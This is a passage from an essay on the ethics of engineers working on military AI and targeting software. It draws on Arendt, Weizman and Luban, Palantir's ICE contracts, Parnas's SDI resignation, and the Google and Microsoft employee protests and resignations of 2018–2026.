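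Pay, shares and loyalty can also affect her judgement. Qureshi says that Palantir paid less than its competitors and that people commonly stayed for five years or more. He remembers colleagues laughing at a company pamphlet that imagined a valuation of $100 billion. Greed is therefore a poor explanation of why they joined. By the time he wrote his essay, the company was worth $97.4 billion and most early employees had done very well. Someone who accepted low pay for a cause may find it hard to admit that the cause has gone wrong, and harder still once her shares have made her rich. The sign of this is that she keeps putting off the decision until the next share payout or the end of a friend's project. She can counter it by asking whether she would take the same job today, for the salary alone, among strangers.

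Finally, an engineer can keep using the same justification after her customer has changed. She may have a good reason to help an army defend its border, and still give that reason after the army invades a neighbour. The sign is that she defends her work by naming the customer instead of describing what it is doing now. To guard against this, she could date her justification and write a new one whenever the customer starts a war, changes its leaders or loosens its rules for strikes.

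### Arendt and Weizman on lesser evils

The second failure is close to the one that worried Hannah Arendt in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964). After the Second World War, many German officials said they had stayed in their jobs to prevent something worse. They accused people who had withdrawn from public life of caring only about their own souls. Arendt answered that those who choose the lesser evil quickly forget that they chose evil. She pointed out that the Nazis persecuted the Jews in gradual steps. People accepted each step, arguing that resistance would lead to something worse, and they kept arguing this even when the Nazis were murdering the Jews and nothing worse was possible. She also thought the regime deliberately used this argument to condition its officials to accept evil.

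Arendt also answered the argument from replaceability. Defendants at the post-war trials said they were cogs in a machine and that anyone else would have done the same. She thought a court should then ask why the defendant became a cog, or remained one.

She says that most of her essay applies to totalitarian states, where almost every public job implicated the person who held it. An American engineer is in a very different position because she can resign, vote and complain to Congress. But she can still forget what she originally objected to if she compares each release only with the last one.

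The architect Eyal Weizman, in *The Least of All Possible Evils* (2011), extends the criticism to armies that calculate civilian deaths. The duty of proportionality sets no threshold for how many deaths are excessive. Weizman describes a 2002 meeting where the Israeli military lawyer Daniel Reisner asked experts how many civilian deaths they would accept to kill one armed militant in a particular scenario. Their answers averaged 3.14, a precise-looking figure based only on opinions. Weizman argues that calculating comes to justify the strike, and that people make each calculation as if the earlier deaths hadn't happened.

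Weizman's *Forensic architecture* gives an American example. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Marc Garlasco planned air strikes on Iraqi leaders for the Pentagon, using software that predicted civilian deaths. If it predicted 30 or more, the defense secretary or the president had to approve the strike. Garlasco says planners began with about 300 targets over the limit and cut that to about 25 by changing the angle, fuse and size of the bombs.

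If the predictions were accurate, those changes saved lives, which counts in favour of calculating. But ten strikes with 29 predicted deaths each could kill 290 people without either official's signature. An engineer could reduce this problem by showing the approver a running total of predicted deaths for the campaign next to the estimate for each strike.

Weizman also shows how the grey area can move. In excerpts from the book, published by e-flux (2012), Reisner says he allows what is in the white zone and forbids what is in the black, but "I don't stop at grey". He began defending targeted killings in 2000, when most governments considered them illegal. Eight years later he thought they were well within the bounds of legitimacy, partly because of the attacks of 11 September 2001. He explained that when enough states behave alike, their behaviour can become customary law. So if an engineer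 promises to refuse only what is clearly illegal, her customer can help to move that limit.

The limit can also move the other way. After leaving the Pentagon, Garlasco investigated cluster bombs for Human Rights Watch, and Weizman considers that work central to the treaty that banned them.

### What it costs to refuse every lesser evil

When officials follow Arendt's advice to go home, the harm falls mostly on other people. Someone an official could have saved by staying may die because the official left. In *Complicity and Lesser Evils* (2021), the legal philosopher David Luban tests her view on two lawyers who stayed in their jobs in Nazi Germany. He argues that if people could do some good by staying even there, her advice is too simple, though he stresses that he isn't equating any present government with Hitler's.

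Helmuth James von Moltke worked in military intelligence and tried to make the army obey international law. He once argued alone against 25 others, and he persuaded some colleagues to oppose criminal orders. Luban finds that Moltke contributed nothing directly to the regime's crimes. He was also a leading member of the resistance and died for it.

Bernhard Lösener, a much harder case, was the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jewish affairs. He helped draft the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, which took away Jews' rights as citizens. He fought for clauses that reduced the number of people the laws covered, and he later claimed to have persuaded the SS leader Heinrich Himmler not to deport 20,000 Jews in mixed marriages. Luban doubts parts of this account, because Himmler may have had other reasons for sparing them and Lösener's superior might not have replaced him with a fanatic. Lösener held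 the post for ten years but describes only occasional battles, and his routine work was probably harmful. Luban still accepts that he saved many people, perhaps thousands, and could have done nothing for them by leaving.

Luban therefore concludes that Arendt was wrong to think staying must corrupt a person's judgement. But he chose two unusual men because each had a serious claim to have saved lives, so their stories don't show how often staying works. Any official could also give Lösener's defence that a zealot would have replaced him. The evidence for his claim is a record of particular clauses that he fought to change.

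Luban argues that an official who stays must keep trying to do some good or prevent some definite harm, and must have room to manoeuvre, which depends on having allies or at least silent sympathisers. Without them, Luban agrees with Arendt that the official should leave. He also suspects that objecting out loud helps people keep their judgement, because they have to rehearse their reasons and would be embarrassed to back down later.

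This is a better guide for an engineer than a rule against ever choosing a lesser evil. She may stay while she is still winning particular changes, but changes she won years ago don't justify staying.

### Palantir and US immigration enforcement

Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which began in 2011, shows how hard it is to keep a limit in place. Qureshi says that during Donald Trump's first presidency, Palantir stopped working with Enforcement and Removal Operations, the branch that arrests and deports people, but kept working with Homeland Security Investigations, which investigates crime. He describes the company's general policy as working with most grey-area institutions "unless they're clearly bad" and trusting the democratic process to improve them.

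As Qureshi tells it, this passed the test, because Palantir had named work it wouldn't do for an existing customer. But the limit was fragile. It protected migrants only if the investigators didn't pass their findings to the removal officers, and a software supplier may not be able to see whether they do.

In 2025 Palantir won a $30 million contract, without competitive bidding, to build ImmigrationOS. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes this as an AI platform that identifies noncitizens and tracks deportations. Palantir had earlier avoided the branch responsible for deportation, so it was no longer keeping to its own limit.

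Weeks after the deal, 13 former employees condemned Palantir's work with the Trump administration in an open letter. NPR's *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* (2025) reports that they included software engineers, managers and a former member of the privacy and civil liberties team. They said they had joined believing in a code of conduct that promised responsible development of AI. The letter, called "The Scouring of the Shire", accused Palantir of violating that code, according to 1440's *In 2025, more than 10 former Palantir employees published a letter*. The signatories were a tiny share of Palantir's past and present staff, and they risked less than current employees would have because they had already left. But they judged the contract by a promise the company had made before signing it, and limits should be set in advance in this way.

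In January 2026, after federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in Minneapolis, many Palantir employees asked whether the company should work with ICE at all. Its leaders replied in part that the software improved "ICE's operational effectiveness", according to WIRED's *Palantir Defends Work With ICE to Staff Following Killing of Alex Pretti*. In a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had criticised its immigration work, Palantir (2026) said it cared about the competent functioning of essential government institutions, and also about how its products are used and how close they come to possible human rights violations.

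Effectiveness is a benefit only if the operation ought to succeed, and the employees were questioning whether it should. Palantir's better defence is that it trusts democracy. Trump won the 2024 election after promising mass deportations, and a software company arguably shouldn't overrule the voters. But respect for elections can't explain why the company changed its position, because Trump also won in 2016 and Palantir kept away from the removal branch then. It might have better safeguards now, or it might think the need is greater. An employee who wants to know if the reasoning still holds should ask which of these changed, and what Palantir would refuse to build for ICE today.

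None of this proves that ImmigrationOS is wrong. Someone could argue that it leads to fewer mistaken arrests, and evidence could support or refute that. But staff may not be able to have that argument with people who can act on it. WIRED's *Palantir Employees Are Starting to Wonder if They're the Bad Guys* quotes a current employee who says people aren't really afraid to speak up against Karp, but doubt that it would do anything.

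### Stop conditions for a targeting engineer

Palantir's old line failed partly because the people who could move it also wanted the contract. An engineer can protect her own limits better by writing down stop conditions in advance, meaning facts that would make her leave the work. She should be able to observe these facts from inside the company, without waiting for a public inquiry. The sample below uses invented thresholds.

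| Stop condition | How she would know |
|---|---|
| A release removes the no-strike check, or lets users skip it without giving a reason, and nobody restores it within 30 days | Release notes and the code |
| In any month, more than 5 per cent of approvals take less than five minutes | The software's timing log |
| For 90 days, neither she nor a cleared colleague outside her management chain can see reports of false alarms, overridden warnings and mistaken strikes | Managers refuse or ignore her requests |
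| The customer wants the software to mark a class of target that it didn't mark when she joined, such as people instead of vehicles | A new label in the training data or a new option on the screen |

The second condition uses a share of approvals because an average can mislead. If half the reviews take 20 minutes and half take ten seconds, the average is about ten minutes. A five-minute minimum wouldn't stop a large campaign. At the Iran campaign's pace of about 340 targets a day, reviewing would take around 28 hours a day, or three people working ten-hour shifts. The minimum wouldn't guarantee careful reviews either, since an officer can leave the screen open and do something else. If the timing log is on a classified network that her company can't see, she should treat it like a missing error report.

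Such a list might miss a failure like the strike on the school in Minab. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that may never have appeared in Maven, so an engineer watching Maven's own checks might have noticed nothing. The third condition was more likely to reveal the problem, because CENTCOM shared so little of the inquiry that an engineer who asked for error reports would probably have received almost nothing.

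A list can also be too strict. If she leaves over a bug that her colleagues would have fixed in a week, there may be nobody to maintain the protective features she built. The 30-day and 90-day limits give the company time to correct a mistake. She can check each condition by asking whether she would have refused the job if it had been true on her first day. If not, it is a reason to complain but probably not a reason to leave. Luban's point about allies suggests one more condition, that nobody who could help her is still willing to do so.

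She shouldn't be the only person who holds the list, because she will be tempted to reinterpret it when a condition is met. Her manager has a reason to keep her, and her spouse may depend on her salary. A former colleague who has left the company and sold any shares would be a better choice. Twice a year, on fixed dates, the former colleague should ask her whether any condition has been met and what she has tried to change since they last spoke.

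The list must not contain classified information, and a lawyer who knows the secrecy rules should read it before the engineer shares it. Even answering "yes" to a question about a new class of target could reveal an operation. A cleared colleague could keep a second copy and check the facts, so that the person outside needs to hear only that it is time to leave. The engineer should be able to add a condition at any time, but any change that loosens the list should take effect only after six months.

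## Choosing how to refuse, and what refusal achieves

An engineer who reaches one of her stop conditions still has to decide how to refuse. She could turn down a single task, move to another team, sign a petition, join a union, resign quietly or resign in public. The later options usually require more personal sacrifice, but they aren't always more effective.

### Refusing while keeping the job

If an engineer declines to build a faster approval button, her manager will probably give the task to a colleague. Her refusal changes the product only if nobody else has the skill, or if she persuades someone with authority. She could get a worse review or even lose her job, because most American employees work "at will" and a firm can dismiss them for turning down lawful work. Many states, however, forbid firing someone for refusing to break the law. Federal law also makes employers accommodate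 religious objections unless doing so would substantially burden the business, and a moral belief can count if she holds it as strongly as others hold a religion. In Britain, discrimination law protects some philosophical beliefs, probably including pacifism. These rules are much less likely to protect an objection to one customer or one war.

An engineer who moves to another team reduces her own part in the strikes and deprives the targeting team of her skills. She may lose seniority and expertise, and she has no general legal right to a transfer, though an employer might offer one to accommodate a protected belief. Moving helps only if the firm's military and civilian products are separate. An engineer at Palantir could switch from Maven to hospital software, but Google sells the same Gemini models to the Pentagon and to its other customers. Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced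 Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who worried that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways".

### Acting with colleagues

A petition can affect decisions that no single engineer controls, such as whether the firm signs a contract. Signing a petition carries little risk when thousands of others sign too, but organisers take a bigger risk. Hossam Nasr, the Microsoft engineer who hadn't known what his cloud work supported, helped start a staff campaign called No Azure for Apartheid. In October 2024 he organised a vigil on the company's campus for people killed in Gaza. He told In These Times that Microsoft fired him by phone the next day.

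American labour law protects employees who act together over their pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. It may not cover a petition about a customer unless the signatories connect it to their own working conditions. It also excludes supervisors, so senior managers who sign usually have less protection than junior colleagues.

A union can change every engineer's terms of work, and its members can threaten to stop work together. Fortune (2026) reports on a union vote among Google DeepMind's UK staff, who wanted an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds. The wider campaign against Google's military contracts includes plans for "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

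Organising takes months, and members who strike lose pay. British law protects workers from dismissal for joining a union and gives unions a way to seek recognition from a reluctant employer. But a lawful strike needs a ballot and has to be mainly about employment matters. A demand for the right to refuse a project is more clearly an employment matter than a demand that Google cancel its Pentagon deal.

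Organised refusal can also put pressure on colleagues who disagree. In the 1980s thousands of university scientists pledged to take no money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, published in The Scientist, Ruina objected that scientists shouldn't use peer pressure to influence one another's research for reasons other than academic merit. A reply in the same publication, *SDI threatens more than academic freedom*, defended scientists' right to turn down political money and to tell other scientists about their resistance. Both points are reasonable, and an engineer can respect both by asking her colleagues to sign a petition without treating those who don't as accomplices.

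### Leaving quietly or in public

An engineer who resigns quietly withdraws her labour, but the firm may never learn why unless she tells her manager. She loses her salary and any unvested shares but keeps her good standing with future employers. She can generally leave legally once she has served her notice.

A public resignation gives other people information, but it can be much harder on the person who resigns. The engineer Richard Ruquist was an early enthusiast for a missile shield, but after many analyses he concluded that a defence in space would be vulnerable. In *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars* (1988), he explains that he left a major SDI contractor in February 1987 so that he could criticise the programme. He says the decision profoundly affected his family and his career.

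An engineer who resigns in public is still bound by secrecy rules. American law protects a defence contractor's employee who tells Congress, an inspector general or certain other authorities about lawbreaking, gross waste or a serious danger to public safety. It doesn't protect her if she gives classified information to a reporter.

### David Parnas and the missile shield

In May 1985 the SDI office asked David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join a panel on the software that would control the missile shield. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* reported that the panel's ten members each earned $1,000 a day. Parnas resigned on 28 June and submitted eight short essays explaining why nobody could trust the software. He did not object to military work in general. He had spent more than eight years on software for military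 aircraft and remained a consultant to the US Navy.

Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, begins by comparing software with older kinds of engineering. In many physical systems, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so engineers can calculate how the system will behave between the points they test. Software has too many separate states for programmers to test them all, and a tiny change can produce a completely different result. Programmers make large programs reliable by running them in realistic conditions and correcting the faults they find. Parnas noted that programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter to make such corrections.

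None of this was possible for the missile shield. Nobody could rehearse a full nuclear attack, and a real one would end before anyone could fix the program. The software would have to tell warheads from decoys, although the enemy could change the characteristics of both during an attack. It would also have to keep working while the enemy destroyed parts of its network. Parnas concluded that the shield's builders could never be confident they had succeeded.

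He didn't think mathematical proof would help. The programs he had seen proved correct were all well under 500 lines. Researchers have since verified far larger programs, but his other reason still applies. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody knew enough about a future attack to write a specification they could trust. Other computer scientists disagreed with him. The AI pioneer John McCarthy kept on file a *Statement on SDI* (1985) disputing the claim that the software could not be made reliable.

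Parnas's argument applies only partly to targeting software. Soldiers use Maven every day, and engineers can correct it between strikes. But engineers may discover some faults only after a mistaken strike, and an enemy can still change what its launchers look like.

Some of Parnas's colleagues agreed that the shield's software couldn't be built but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, Parnas (1987) recalls scientists telling him that the project was "good for my laboratory". He asked whether it was honest to take money that the public was spending in the hope of a shield, though he said he was no expert on moral questions. He also said that the SDI office was a poor way to fund research. Nobody on his panel had built real battle-management software, and all its members stood to profit if the programme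 continued. He thought good research should have its own programme, run by scientists and engineers.

Other scientists hoped to gain influence by taking part. In *Military funding in mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston (1987) reports that leaders in his field defended a different Pentagon programme by arguing that mathematicians who cooperated would eventually be able to fix its problems.

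Parnas knew that this sometimes worked. In 1971 the Navy asked him to review a new computer, and he found the design inept. He and Navy scientists defeated the project, but it took them several years because contractors and officials expected the computer to advance their careers. He saw little hope of doing the same at SDI. He said the officers there believed their job was to get more funding and left a higher authority to decide what was best for peace and security.

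Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts, but he didn't. He was also a professor, so he didn't depend on SDI for his living the way an engineer at a contractor would. He later decided he wanted no more contracts with the US military, because he thought it was likely to misuse even reasonable weapons. He still shared the aim of people who defend targeting software, since he approved of developing more precise weapons that would spare bystanders, but only if something like an international police force controlled them.

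Parnas's resignation didn't end SDI, but it attracted press coverage in North America and Europe. Two scientific journals also published all eight of his essays, so readers could judge his reasons for themselves. The United States never built the shield Reagan had described, but its cost and the end of the Cold War explain that at least as well as Parnas's criticism does.

### Google's petitions in 2018 and 2026

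About 4,000 Google employees signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven. The letter began with the belief that "Google should not be in the business of war", and its signers asked the company to cancel the project and promise never to build warfare technology. Google at first defended itself by saying that the contract was only a test on unclassified images, and that the software flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only" (Fortune, 2018). Several employees resigned, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract.

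Staff objected again in 2024, when nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts, according to TIME. In April 2026, news leaked that Google was about to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. More than 600 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work. More than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed it openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Google signed the deal within hours. About 1,000 people had signed the letter by early May, but Google kept the contract.

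| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000 | About 600 before the deal, 1,000 soon after |
| Approximate share of staff | 5 per cent | 0.3 per cent, then 0.5 per cent |
| Stage of the contract | Already running, with a renewal due | Hours from signature |
| Other suppliers | Palantir took over afterwards | OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to similar terms |
| Google's response | Didn't renew | Signed |

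The percentages assume that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had roughly 85,000 employees in 2018 and 190,000 in 2026.

The second petition was much smaller, partly because staff had less time and information. Many employees still didn't know about the deal in May. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Project Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that Google had learned from the first revolt and had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. But Google kept the contract for months afterwards, and the lack of time can't explain that.

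Worries about job security probably also discouraged some ordinary engineers from signing. Laura Nolan says layoffs have weakened employees' position, and that companies think AI may be able to replace engineers. This explanation is less convincing for leading researchers, because rival companies still wanted to hire them. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several, including a co-leader of Gemini, left for competing laboratories.

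Rival suppliers and government pressure made it easier for Google's leaders to say yes. They could point out that the Pentagon already had other AI models, and they had just watched the government punish Anthropic for refusing similar terms. Collins, in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, writes that Google agreed to avoid the same punishment. Google hasn't confirmed this, but refusing in 2026 could have lost it customers throughout the defence industry, whereas in 2018 it risked losing a contract and some favour with the Pentagon.

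But Google's leaders had begun to change their minds before the government threatened Anthropic. They removed the ban on weapons work from the company's AI principles in February 2025, citing global competition, and by that December the Pentagon was offering a Gemini chatbot to all its staff. When employees petitioned in 2018, the leaders were still deciding what military work to accept. By 2026 petitioners faced leaders who had mostly decided, and who told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the military. The leaders' earlier change of mind is the explanation that best fits the timing, though government pressure probably made it harder for them to change course.

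OpenAI is a useful comparison because it faced the same government and similar competition. After it signed its Pentagon deal, employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and reopened parts of it. OpenAI didn't withdraw, but the protests seem to have helped change the terms. Google's deal drew less public attention, so its leaders had less reason to reopen it.

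### The resignations of 2026

René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android security, told colleagues on 18 May that he was leaving, according to TechSpot's *Android engineer leaves Google amid concerns over defense*. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026) quotes him as saying he is a pacifist and won't work for militaries "engaging in offensive warfare", though he considers strictly defensive action somewhat different. He also criticised Google for abandoning its carbon-neutrality goals and for making such decisions without internal debate. In his view, the American government had already shown that what it calls a "lawful purpose" can violate international law.

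Mayrhofer combined two forms of refusal. He agreed to stay until 31 August to hand over his projects, but immediately stopped any work on AI systems that the Pentagon deal might cover. An engineer with useful knowledge of a protective feature could likewise stop the work she objects to but stay long enough to hand over the feature, so that her colleagues can keep it running.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, resigned in October. She had joined in 2023 to work on AI for routing electricity more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that she began to doubt her role when she learned about Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google provides AI tools to Israel's military. She stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. She told Biddle she could no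 longer work for a company that was going to help kill people or make it easier "to escalate the brutality of war". In April she had complained that managers answered concerns by asking staff to trust the leadership.

Liguori's letter to colleagues went beyond military contracts. She no longer believed that Google's technology would benefit society overall, and she called the race to deploy AI agents a "net evil". A Pentagon contract limited to defensive work might have satisfied Mayrhofer, but probably not Liguori.

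Alex Turner left in June over the Pentagon deal. Jeff Dean left in August to start his own AI venture, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. His departure shouldn't count as a protest, since nobody has published evidence that he left over the deal.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft withdrew some services from a military customer in 2025, after more than a year of staff protest. In May, the company said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped it to prepare air strikes. Microsoft then ordered another review,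 and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

Smith said the review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, and he credited the newspaper but not the protesters. In August, protesters including current employees had occupied his office, and Microsoft had fired several staff who took part in protests. The press report was clearly the immediate cause, since Microsoft had kept the services going through months of protest but acted within seven weeks of the report. The campaign may still have helped by making the contracts controversial, so that executives found the new evidence harder to dismiss.

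Microsoft could also cite its own terms of service, which forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. A supplier that has accepted "any lawful use" has no such term to enforce. Microsoft's decision was limited, since it kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The Guardian also reported that Unit 8200 planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud.

### Who does the work afterwards

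The usual objection to refusal is that someone with fewer scruples will do the work. Unit 8200's plan supports this objection, as do Palantir's move into Project Maven after Google left and the Pentagon's recruitment of OpenAI and other firms when Anthropic refused its terms. In each case the customer could turn to someone else, though nobody has shown that the replacement did more harm. The objection has little force against Mayrhofer or Liguori, who weren't building targeting software and so didn't leave a targeting job for a less careful engineer to fill.

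The objection is stronger against an engineer who is the only person defending a no-strike warning. She could first decline other work or organise with colleagues, and resign only once she can no longer protect the warning.

Defenders of refusal say it makes the work harder. There is some evidence for this at Google. *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Fortune, 2026) reports employees saying that delayed models, departures and a bruising internal fight over defence contracts had left insiders wondering whether the company had lost its way in AI. The newest Gemini model was months behind schedule in August, but this doesn't show how much of the delay, if any, came from the contract dispute.

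Ordinary resignations probably cost a large firm too little to change its decision. Suppose 30 engineers leave, each post stays empty for four months, and each engineer is worth $1 million a year to the company (all invented figures). The firm loses $10 million. Reuters reported that the Pentagon's deals with leading AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, so the loss would be 5 per cent of one contract at that maximum. Losing one leading researcher might cost the firm more, particularly if others followed.

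There is better evidence that information from insiders can change what happens. Microsoft acted after reporters published what people inside Unit 8200 had told them, and OpenAI reopened its deal once customers and staff knew about it. An engineer who resigns publicly can provide such information if she has any that she may lawfully disclose. Parnas's essays were useful because they explained exactly which tests nobody could carry out. A letter saying only that a company has lost its values gives the public much less information, though it may encourage colleagues who feel the same.

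Refusal can also sustain a shared expectation that certain work is off limits. The first Google revolt led the company to publish principles that ruled out weapons work for nearly seven years. Beatrice Nolan reports that the revolt also made Google wary of defence projects. The principles gave employees a standard to appeal to, and in their 2024 letter, DeepMind staff accused Google of breaking its own rules. By 2026 Google had deleted the relevant rule, and the petitioners appealed instead to the company's reputation and to the harm its AI might do.

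The 2018 refusal had a lasting but not permanent effect. A norm that depends on one firm's published principles lasts only as long as its executives find it worth keeping. Engineers who want something harder to remove could ask for a right to refuse in their employment contracts, as DeepMind's UK staff did. Google could still sell to the Pentagon, but it would then have to find people willing to do the work.
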